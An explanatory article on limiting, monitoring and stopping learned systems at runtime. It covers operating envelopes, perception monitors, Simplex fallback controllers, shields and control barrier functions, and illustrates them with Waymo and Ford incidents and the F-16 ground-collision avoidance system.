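# Limiting, monitoring and stopping learned systems while they run, and testing them on edge cases

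## What goes wrong in learned systems and where limits, monitors and stops act

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, a model that screens X-rays for cancer, and a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. Developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The trained component handles many inputs that its developers never thought of, but it fails on others, and the developers usually cannot tell in advance which.

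Engineers therefore build safeguards around learned components. Limits restrict where a system may operate and what it may do there. A runtime monitor checks the system's inputs, internal state, outputs or surroundings during use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A stop takes the system out of action without creating a new danger. Before release, testers also look for edge cases, which are rare conditions or combinations of conditions, inside or at the border of the intended use, that may cause failure. These safeguards and tests target unacceptable errors, which are too harmful to tolerate above a stated, very low rate. Failing to detect a pedestrian can be such an error, unlike a poor film recommendation.

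### Why nobody can write the full specification

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written requirement. Engineers split it into smaller requirements, write code for each, and verify the code against the text. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assumes that they can do this at every level, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out. A pedestrian detector breaks this assumption at the first step, the written requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. A rule about two legs and an upright posture would leave out a wheelchair user and anyone bent over a pushchair.

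Engineers can still write partial requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that a bounding box, the rectangle a detector draws around a person, may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A tester can check this on any labelled image, but the requirement leaves out the hard part, which is defining what counts as a pedestrian.

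Training examples serve as an implicit and imprecise specification, as *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) observes. They define the right answer only for the images in the collection. Testing cannot cover all other possible images, because even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) therefore judges complete testing infeasible for images and video. Better documentation would not solve the problem either, because there is no short, explicit description of the right output for each input. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that this is why designers use learning for perception.

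### What average accuracy leaves out

Without a specification to verify against, developers usually report accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model gave the right answer. Accuracy counts every error equally, so two obstacle detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Overlooking a pedestrian 200 metres away in a single frame does no harm if the next frame corrects the error, but overlooking someone 15 metres away for a full second may kill them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles.

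Test accuracy is also too coarse a measure for safety-critical use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold at which commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. A detector that processes ten frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them makes 36 errors an hour. Most of those errors, perhaps all, will be harmless, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many are. A test set of ten thousand images will almost certainly contain no instance of an event that occurs once in a billion images.

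### Four sources of failure

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers say it may work; the driving and aviation industries call this the operational design domain. Systems can fail when people use them in conditions they cannot handle. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia, and both their drivers died. Ford's hands-free mode was controlling steering and speed, while the human driver was responsible for watching the road. The car was travelling at 72.4 mph where the limit was 45. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was likely beyond the capability of the car's collision avoidance systems. It also found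 that the driver was impaired and probably using her phone. But Ford did not require the car's speed-limiting assistance to be on during hands-free driving, and the NTSB has since asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum operating speeds.

Other failures come from inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Ferreira and colleagues describe a model that labels every pixel of a street scene from a fixed list of classes. The list has no class for dogs, so the model labels a dog crossing the road as something else. A model's confidence does not reliably reveal such errors. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits, and it classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability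 of at least 0.95.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which the driverless-taxi company Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The software did not predict well how such a combination moves. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare but did not trace the error to its training data. Cars that run the same software share its weaknesses, so a rare error can recur across a fleet for as long as the situation that causes it lasts.

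The most awkward failures occur on ordinary inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in images of a landing approach and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It erred on about 20% of the images, by a fairly strict standard for the position of the box around the runway. Some images showed the runway from positions outside the operating envelope, and others had unusual brightness or texture. The published shares imply that the network still erred on about one in five of the images that remained after discarding both kinds. Engineers call an input "out-of-model-scope" if a particular model errs on it, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

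Finally, performance can fall because of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer. For example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer will have to detect people in winter coats a few months later. Changes to the system itself can also cause failures. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. Some of its cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software had determined that they were in the bus's way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature that made cars yield to buses was older and had not caused this before. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, and began to install a correction on 5 November.

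### One decision, from sensor to action

Waymo gives its own account of how its cars turn sensor data into movement in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras pick up signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. A fast network combines these signals to identify objects and their properties. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. Another network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory. A separate validation layer checks that trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws before the car follows it.

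NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles.

A limit could have acted at two points. The earlier one is the operating envelope, where rules about maps and weather can keep a car off that road during heavy rain. Waymo introduced restrictions of this kind the same day. The later one is a safety filter, such as Waymo's validation layer, which checks each proposed action and blocks or alters those that could lead to harm. A safety filter has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time, so the filter must intervene much earlier.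 The filter also has to check for the right hazards. Without a rule about water, it would allow a path through standing water that touches no object and breaks no traffic law. Waymo calls its layer a hard backstop but also describes it as AI-based, and a learned check can make the same kinds of errors as other learned systems. The company gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or fails to.

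The monitor in this case is whatever detects the water. It can miss deep water, so that the car drives in at full speed, or it can raise a false alarm, so that the car brakes hard on a road that is only wet, with traffic behind it. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. In the April incident, the alarm was correct but the response to it was too weak.

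The car next needed to reach a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. In automated driving this is called a minimal risk condition. Standing on a dry shoulder short of the water would qualify, standing in a traffic lane is doubtful, and standing in the flood would not qualify. A fallback controller, simpler and better verified than the learned one, could take over to bring the car there. People can also intervene from outside by pausing, overriding or ending the system's activity, which is generally called interruption. Waymo did this for a whole city when it suspended its service in San Antonio, as the transport news site TTNews reported.

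A safe state is of little use if something releases the system from it too soon. On a clear morning in January 2026, after the correction for school buses, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children. The software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash. Here a person made the missed detection, after the car had already stopped in the right place.

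Testing would have come before any of this. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic reacts to the car, because the other vehicles in a replay of recorded data don't react. For the flood, testers could simulate the same road under different depths of water. They would also have to choose the right criterion for passing, because what happened in April would have passed a test that only required the car to slow down.

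To compare monitors, engineers express both errors as shares of all cases. The residual hazard is the share in which the model errs and the monitor lets the error through. The availability cost is the share in which the model is right and the monitor rejects it anyway. Dario and colleagues measured both for the runway detector with three kinds of monitor in series, which checked the operating envelope, the appearance of the image and the network's internal values. For every 1,000 test images, their results come to this:

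| | Monitors accept | Monitors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 105 (missed detections) | 97 |
| Model right | 487 | 311 (false alarms) |

The residual hazard is thus 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. The monitors caught just under half of the errors and rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. But about half of the false alarms were for images outside the operating envelope, where the system was not meant to operate.

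### Origins in fault-tolerant engineering

Monitors and fallback controllers predate machine learning. They come from fault-tolerant engineering, which accepts that parts will fail and tries to prevent those failures from causing accidents. In the classic form, experts analyse the hazards, write safety rules, and build a monitor that checks measured states against them. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with a human. The rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. At speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/2a, so a robot moving at 2 metres a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre. Instruments supply every number in the rule. The same approach works at much higher speeds. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed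 out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

Camera images do not fit this scheme. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle but cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but nobody can write a rule about raw pixel values that does so. While the system runs, there is also no ground truth to check its output against. Cheng and colleagues list possible detection errors (a missed object, a ghost object, the wrong class, the wrong size) and point out that a monitor cannot observe any of them directly. It has to infer them, for instance from a second sensor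 or from an object that vanishes between two frames. Older safety controllers took the perception software's output as correct. Many newer monitors learn from data what normal operation looks like, so they can fail in some of the same ways as the model they watch.

There is even less to measure in free text. Whether a command to delete old files is safe depends on which files they are, who asked, and what else relies on them. A filter can check the command against a list of permitted ones, but a permitted command can still do serious damage if it runs in the wrong folder.

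## Specifying the conditions a system may work in

The operating envelope limits a learned system before it makes any decisions. Permissions serve much the same purpose for software agents. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines the envelope as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". In one of its examples, a vehicle may drive only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. In another, a truck may collect parts from a seaport and take them by one set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in the daytime only.

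The J3016 wording covers the conditions the designers intended the system for, but the system can still fail in them. ISO 34503, a standard for writing envelopes (ISO, 2023), is stricter and covers the conditions in which the designers mean the vehicle to operate safely. In its 2024 guidance, which Dario and colleagues quote, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an envelope for a smaller unit, a single AI component. An aircraft could then be fit to land in rain even though its camera-based runway detector is not fit for use in rain.

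ISO 34503 sorts conditions into three groups: fixed scenery, such as lanes, junctions and bridges; the environment, which includes weather, light and radio connectivity; and moving things, including the vehicle itself. An annex adds conditions inside the vehicle, which would include sensor health. The standard also distinguishes the envelope from the "target operational domain", the conditions that occur where the vehicle will work. If a city gets snow every winter and the envelope excludes snow, the developer needs a plan for when it snows.

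### From hazards to ranges

Engineers usually find the relevant conditions by working backwards from accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself after the driver has left it at a drop-off point. It starts from the safety requirement that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. It then takes a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and lists the events that lead to it and follow from it. It organises these events in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into causes joined by "and" and "or", and follows each branch down to something measurable. The detector may fail because of rain, fog, snow, poor light, a low sun or high speed, and the brakes may fail to stop the car in time on a wet or sandy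 surface.

Each of these conditions then gets a unit and a set of ranges. In the parking example, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres, and high speed begins at 60 km/h. These classes only describe the conditions, and someone still has to decide which of them the car may drive in. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose refining the boundaries with simulations. A decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no questions, separates the runs in which the car stayed safe from those in which it didn't.

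People need to review the rules that this step produces, because two of the published rules contradict each other. For certain light and visibility conditions, one rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the envelope. Another rule, for the same conditions, places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it as long as the rain is not too heavy. Under these rules, a car doing 60 km/h in dry weather is both outside and inside the envelope.

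The requirement about pedestrians also lacks a tolerated error rate, and without one there is no principled way to decide which conditions belong in the envelope. Suppose an operator will accept one overlooked pedestrian in a million encounters, and tests suggest a rate of one in ten million in light rain and one in a hundred thousand in heavy rain. Light rain then belongs in the envelope and heavy rain does not. If the operator accepted one in ten thousand, both would belong. A complete specification therefore lists each unacceptable error with its tolerated rate, then derives the ranges of conditions. Commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold is such a rate, though few developers of learned components could show that they meet it.

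### A cone in front of the runway

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues trained has an envelope short enough to give in full. The runway must have distinctive markings. It must be fully visible in the image. The landing must take place in clear daylight, without fog or rain. And the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, where six ranges define the cone:

| Variable | Permitted range |
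|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (tilt to the side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

The first three variables fix the aircraft's position and give the cone its shape. At three nautical miles, four degrees to the side is about 390 metres, and the permitted height is roughly 210 to 370 metres. At 0.08 nautical miles, the aircraft may be no more than about 10 metres off the centreline. The other three variables describe how the aircraft is tilted, which determines where the runway appears in the picture.

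The check is a simple rule that compares six numbers with twelve limits and fails if any limit is violated. For example, an aircraft two miles out, on a three-degree descent and one degree left of the centreline, meets the position limits, but if it has a roll angle of 12 degrees, it is outside the envelope.

Dario and colleagues applied this rule to the data they planned to train the detector on, a public collection of synthetic landing images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the cone. The result is surprising because, by their account, the researchers who first wrote this envelope had checked that the collection was relevant to it and representative of it. Dario and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that it is hard to apply one definition of an envelope consistently. At most about 64% of the images meet all four conditions,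 and the share may be lower because the rule tests only position and attitude, and the image records don't include weather.

They discarded the 4,344 images outside the cone before training. Another team might reasonably have kept them, since extra variety may make a network more robust. That team would still have needed the check to know that a count of 12,212 training images overstated the evidence for the conditions that matter by more than half.

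### Measuring the situation or measuring the data

The cone uses variables of the whole system, which instruments other than the camera can measure. Satellite navigation gives the position, and motion sensors give the attitude. Engineers can verify such a rule line by line, and a pilot can understand it and plan around it.

The cone rule's weakness is that it ignores the camera image. For a second test, Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to their images but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the rule gives the same result for a foggy image as for the clear one.

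An envelope can instead list properties of the data, such as the brightness and contrast of an image or the presence of particular runway markings. Brightness limits would catch some of the fog. But limits on data properties are harder to use in planning, because a pilot can't tell from a weather forecast what the average pixel value of a future image will be. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work that uses geometry to calculate, from the permitted positions, where in the image the runway may appear and how large it may be. This works for a flat rectangle of known size, but no comparable calculation exists for the appearance of a crowd at a crossing.

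### Deriving the envelope from recorded data

Separate ranges also do not capture how conditions interact. A car may be safe at 100 km/h and safe on a tight bend but unsafe at 100 km/h on a tight bend, which a list of separate ranges would permit. Experts often cannot write down every such dependency, so Christensen, Köster and colleagues compute the envelope of permitted conditions from states that a system has already been in (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, 2026).

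Each recorded state is a point whose coordinates are measured values, such as altitude and speed. The method places a smooth bump over every point. In the simplest case, a new state at distance d from a recorded one gets an affinity of exp(−d²/2w²), where w is the width of the bump. The affinity is 1 at the recorded state itself, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two. The affinities a₁, a₂ and so on from all the recorded states then combine into a single score:

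A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N)

If two recorded neighbours are each one width away from the new state, its score is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. The new state counts as inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold.

The width of each bump also depends on the data. Where recorded states are dense, a bump extends over a few times the typical gap between neighbours, so the bumps merge into a continuous region. Isolated states get much narrower bumps. If engineers know of states that must stay outside the envelope, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the score at each of those states falls below a fixed limit. The developers then set the threshold using states they held back from the construction. Christensen and colleagues chose it so that the envelope would wrongly exclude at most 10% of future valid states.

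The method was tested on an aircraft collision avoidance system with a known envelope, so its results could be checked. The test of the part that handles vertical manoeuvres used 622,110 recorded states and a million test states. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known envelope, compared with 79% of all the test states. In a separate test, one region of states was left out on purpose. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the remaining points, accepted 55% of the states in that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once the engineers had marked the region as forbidden.

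The method also rejected many valid states. At the chosen threshold, it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, even though its limit on wrongful exclusion was 10%. That limit holds only for future states that resemble the recorded ones, and the recordings contained no states from large parts of the known envelope.

Christensen and colleagues state that their envelope shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so the 10% is not a tolerated rate of harm. If a fleet has often driven too fast in fog without an accident, the envelope will include fast driving in fog. The method is best used to check an envelope that experts have written, because it can reveal combinations they forgot and conditions they allowed without any supporting data.

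### Checking the envelope during use

A monitor for the envelope compares the current value of each condition with its permitted range, many times a second if necessary. Obtaining these values is the hard part. Dario and colleagues could check only one of their four conditions, and ISO 34503 does not cover how to monitor the conditions it lists. If nothing on board can measure a condition, only people can enforce it, for example by not dispatching the vehicle.

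A strict rule can cause trouble when conditions are near the edge of the envelope. J3016 describes a motorway system that drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over, and whose envelope requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system carries on with the help of a digital map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead until they come back. It asks the person to take over when the lines later fade for longer. According to J3016, brief changes like the first do not necessarily count as leaving the envelope, and the automated system determines when they do.

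This is practical, since a car whose system disengaged at every worn patch of paint would be useless and perhaps dangerous. But it also leaves the decision about the limit to the system that the limit is supposed to restrain. ISO asks for an objectively defined boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it. A system can meet both requirements and still tolerate short stretches of worn paint if the developers fix the allowance in advance, say three seconds without visible lines at a given speed, and a separate monitor counts the seconds.

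Engineers can also use graded scores to handle the edge of the permitted conditions. In Christensen and colleagues' method, the score falls smoothly as the system moves away from familiar states, so a first threshold can trigger a warning or a lower speed and a second can end automated operation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed the measured light, weather and speed into a network of conditional probabilities, which estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. Both approaches give earlier notice than a yes-or-no rule, but engineers still have to choose the thresholds and leave a margin for measurement error.

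### Narrowing the envelope after a fault

Operating limits written for a vehicle in working order no longer apply when a sensor fails. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models a driverless car in six urban conditions, including night, rain and fog. After each fault, the car either continues with reduced requirements or is allowed only to bring itself to a safe state.

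How much a sensor matters depends on the weather. The model scores radar at 1.00, lidar at 0.55 and a camera at 0.40 for measuring how fast other objects are approaching. Fog reduces these scores to 0.90, 0.33 and 0.18. If the radars fail in fog, the car is left with the sensors that fog affects most. In that case, the modelled car still had enough sensing ability overall but not towards the front, which was the largest shortfall the analysis found. The design met all its requirements only after Ferreira and Fallahi ruled that a car that loses its cameras, its lidars or its radars may not continue its trip.

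They invented all of these numbers to demonstrate the method, so the results aren't evidence about any real car. The reasoning still applies to real cars, though, and suggests a finer rule than theirs. Their policy depends only on the fault, so a car without radar has to stop even on a clear day. A developer could instead remove fog from the envelope and keep clear daylight, if tests with the radar switched off support it. That would avoid some unnecessary stops, but the developer would have to specify and test a separate envelope for every fault.

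### Can anyone specify the conditions at all?

The obvious objection is that developers use learning where they cannot write a full specification. Dario and colleagues concede that developers often cannot fully specify the operating conditions either. An envelope for such a system would then be either incomplete or so narrow that the system is hardly worth having.

Describing the conditions a system may work in, such as "below 30 km/h, in daylight, on these twelve streets", is easier than describing the right output. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives the example of a motorway system restricted to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. This restriction excludes many hazards without defining any of them. ISO requires a fallback manoeuvre because it accepts that no practical set of permitted conditions will cover everything that happens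 on the road.

These replies justify having an envelope, but they don't make it complete. No limits on place, weather, speed or sensor health would have kept the two Waymo cars in Phoenix away from the towed pickup. ISO's scheme has room for other traffic, so a developer could add a rule about towed vehicles, but only after someone had thought of it. Data-derived envelopes have the same problem to the extent that they use the same variables, because if no variable records whether a vehicle is under tow, the data look the same either way. The runway detector also erred on many images inside its cone. An envelope is therefore good at excluding hazards that people can name and measure, but other hazards need safeguards that act while the system is working inside the envelope.

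## Limiting physical actions with fallback controllers and safety filters

A learned controller will sometimes choose a dangerous action even inside its operating envelope. If it steers a vehicle or aircraft, engineers can often block that action before it does harm, because they can calculate its effects. One method is to switch control of the whole machine to a fallback controller. Another is to use a safety filter, which corrects individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge.

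### The Simplex architecture

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller, now often a neural network, with a fallback controller that may perform poorly but has been proved safe. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified, so a decision module checks each of its commands and switches to the fallback if the command would make recovery impossible.

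*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, applies this to a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its fallback starts by braking as hard as it can. A state of the rover (its position, heading and speed) is recoverable if the fallback could take over there and prevent a collision from then on. More exactly, the recoverable states are the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the rover never leaves while the fallback is in control. By this definition, the car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is not in a recoverable state.

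If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, because the decision module accepts only commands that lead to recoverable states, and the fallback's commands do so by definition. This is true for any advanced controller, so even one that produced random commands would not cause an accident.

The decision module can test a command by simulating one time step and checking that the resulting state is recoverable. If the result is uncertain, it can calculate all the possible next states and check each one. A simpler option is to shrink the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the machine can move in one step, and switch to the fallback controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

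### When a car has to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 6 m/s², but the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car keeps a constant speed in the meantime. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

This is the edge of the recoverable set at that speed, but a switch that triggers only there can act too late. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and finds the car 43.4 metres from the obstacle. It leaves the learned controller running, and that controller accelerates the car at 3 m/s². By the next check the car has covered 2.0 metres and is travelling at 20.3 m/s. It now needs 10.15 + 20.3²/12 = 44.5 metres to stop but has only 41.4 left.

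The switch therefore has to act at 2.0 + 44.5, or about 46.5 metres. Less frequent checks increase this distance, to about 59.6 metres with a check every half second.

These figures assume the worst command the learned controller could give. A decision module that reads the proposed command can wait a little longer. If that command is to hold speed for the next 0.1 seconds, the limit is 45.3 metres.

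### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after an unsafe command until someone re-enabled it, so one bad command could end a mission. Neural Simplex returns control to the advanced controller automatically, under a condition strict enough to stop the two controllers from taking over from each other every fraction of a second.

At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. Phan and colleagues add 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for parts of obstacles that may stick out between its sensor beams. At that speed, the fallback must therefore take over if the next step would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres to an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps at top speed.

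While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. The software simulates one step of each command and uses the result to retrain the network. The penalty for a command that would trigger the switch is 20,000 points, and the reward for one that reaches the target is 10,000. Phan and colleagues preferred this to training on the fallback's commands, which would teach the network to imitate a cautious controller. A learner trained only on corrected actions can also come to rely on the correction.

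The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. Before retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, those figures were 8 and 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover got into. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and the retrained network still needed the fallback to override its remaining unrecoverable commands.

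A second test used a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body. A state is recoverable only if blood glucose will stay above 4 mmol/L after the pump stops, so the switch may have to act while the current reading is still normal. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which on its own reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

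### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a written safety rule and a model of the environment. The computation works backwards from accidents. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for computing shields.

A cart runs on a track divided into cells, with a wall at the end. At each step the controller raises the cart's speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, up to a maximum of three cells per step. The cart then moves that many cells. If the cart has a speed of two and no free cells ahead, a crash is certain, because it still moves one cell after slowing down. If it has a speed of three and two free cells ahead, a crash is also certain, because even slowing to two uses up both cells and leaves the cart in the first situation.

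The computation marks such states as lost and continues until it finds no more. The shield then forbids every action that leads to a lost state. If there are five free cells and the speed is two, the shield forbids speeding up, even though the crash would not happen until two steps later. The controller may still hold its speed or slow down.

If other things move on the track, the computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. An action counts as safe only if the controller can still avoid a crash whatever the modelled environment does next. A shield is more permissive than a Simplex switch because it allows any action that leaves at least one safe way to continue, while a Simplex switch allows only actions from which one particular fallback could recover.

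Engineers can place the shield before the controller, so that the controller chooses only among safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces an unsafe choice. When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no perfectly safe action. If the cart's wheels sometimes slip, for example, a probabilistic shield can block actions whose probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and applied shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead, according to a survey by Könighofer and colleagues, who call the resulting agents the safest then available.

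The main obstacle is the number of states. A cart on a track with 100 cells and four speeds has 400 states, but five such carts together have 400⁵, or about ten trillion. Software can instead analyse only the next few decisions while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues note that their method gives no upper limit on how long this analysis takes, so it suits machines that can safely wait for an answer, as a warehouse cart usually can, but not an aircraft in flight.

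### Control barrier functions

The position and speed of a real car vary continuously, so a table of cells and steps fits them badly. Engineers can instead define a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter then picks the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. A large margin can therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

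For the car above, ignoring the brake delay, a suitable margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance: h = d − v²/12. If the car accelerates at a, the margin changes at the rate −v − va/6. With α(h) equal to h per second, the rule becomes a ≤ 6(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, it has these effects on a learned controller that wants to accelerate at 3 m/s²:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Action after filtering |
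|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 36.7 m | +5 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would let the controller act until the last moment and then brake fully. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently, though doubling α(h) would make it intervene later and more sharply.

The distance d alone would not work as the margin h for this car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. If the car were already too fast, no braking command could satisfy the rule at that instant. For complicated machines, a valid margin can be hard to find. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues that restricts the search to simple linear forms, which are easy to compute but forbid many safe actions.

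When a machine has several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest permitted action. The problem may have no solution, for instance if avoiding one obstacle means steering into another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the machine can then become unsafe.

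### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, has been in service since late 2014. It works like a Simplex switch, although it contains no learned controller and the controller it overrides is the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision from navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. It begins the recovery at the last instant and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

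According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the aircraft in the Arizona rescue was in a 55-degree dive at 10,800 feet and 613 knots. Nearly two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, the system began its recovery. At that speed and dive angle, a 5-g pull takes about 3,800 feet, not counting the height lost while rolling upright. This height is equivalent to the car's braking distance.

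The system acts so late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. A late switch is practical because the ground does not move and the recovery manoeuvre is always the same. Test crews also practised it extensively, completing about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of flights, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

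Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. From 1992 to 2004, before its introduction, US Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents in which a working aircraft flew into the ground, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. The rescues are good evidence that the recovery works in real emergencies, but confirming the 98% figure would also require knowing how often aircraft fitted with the system hit the ground anyway.

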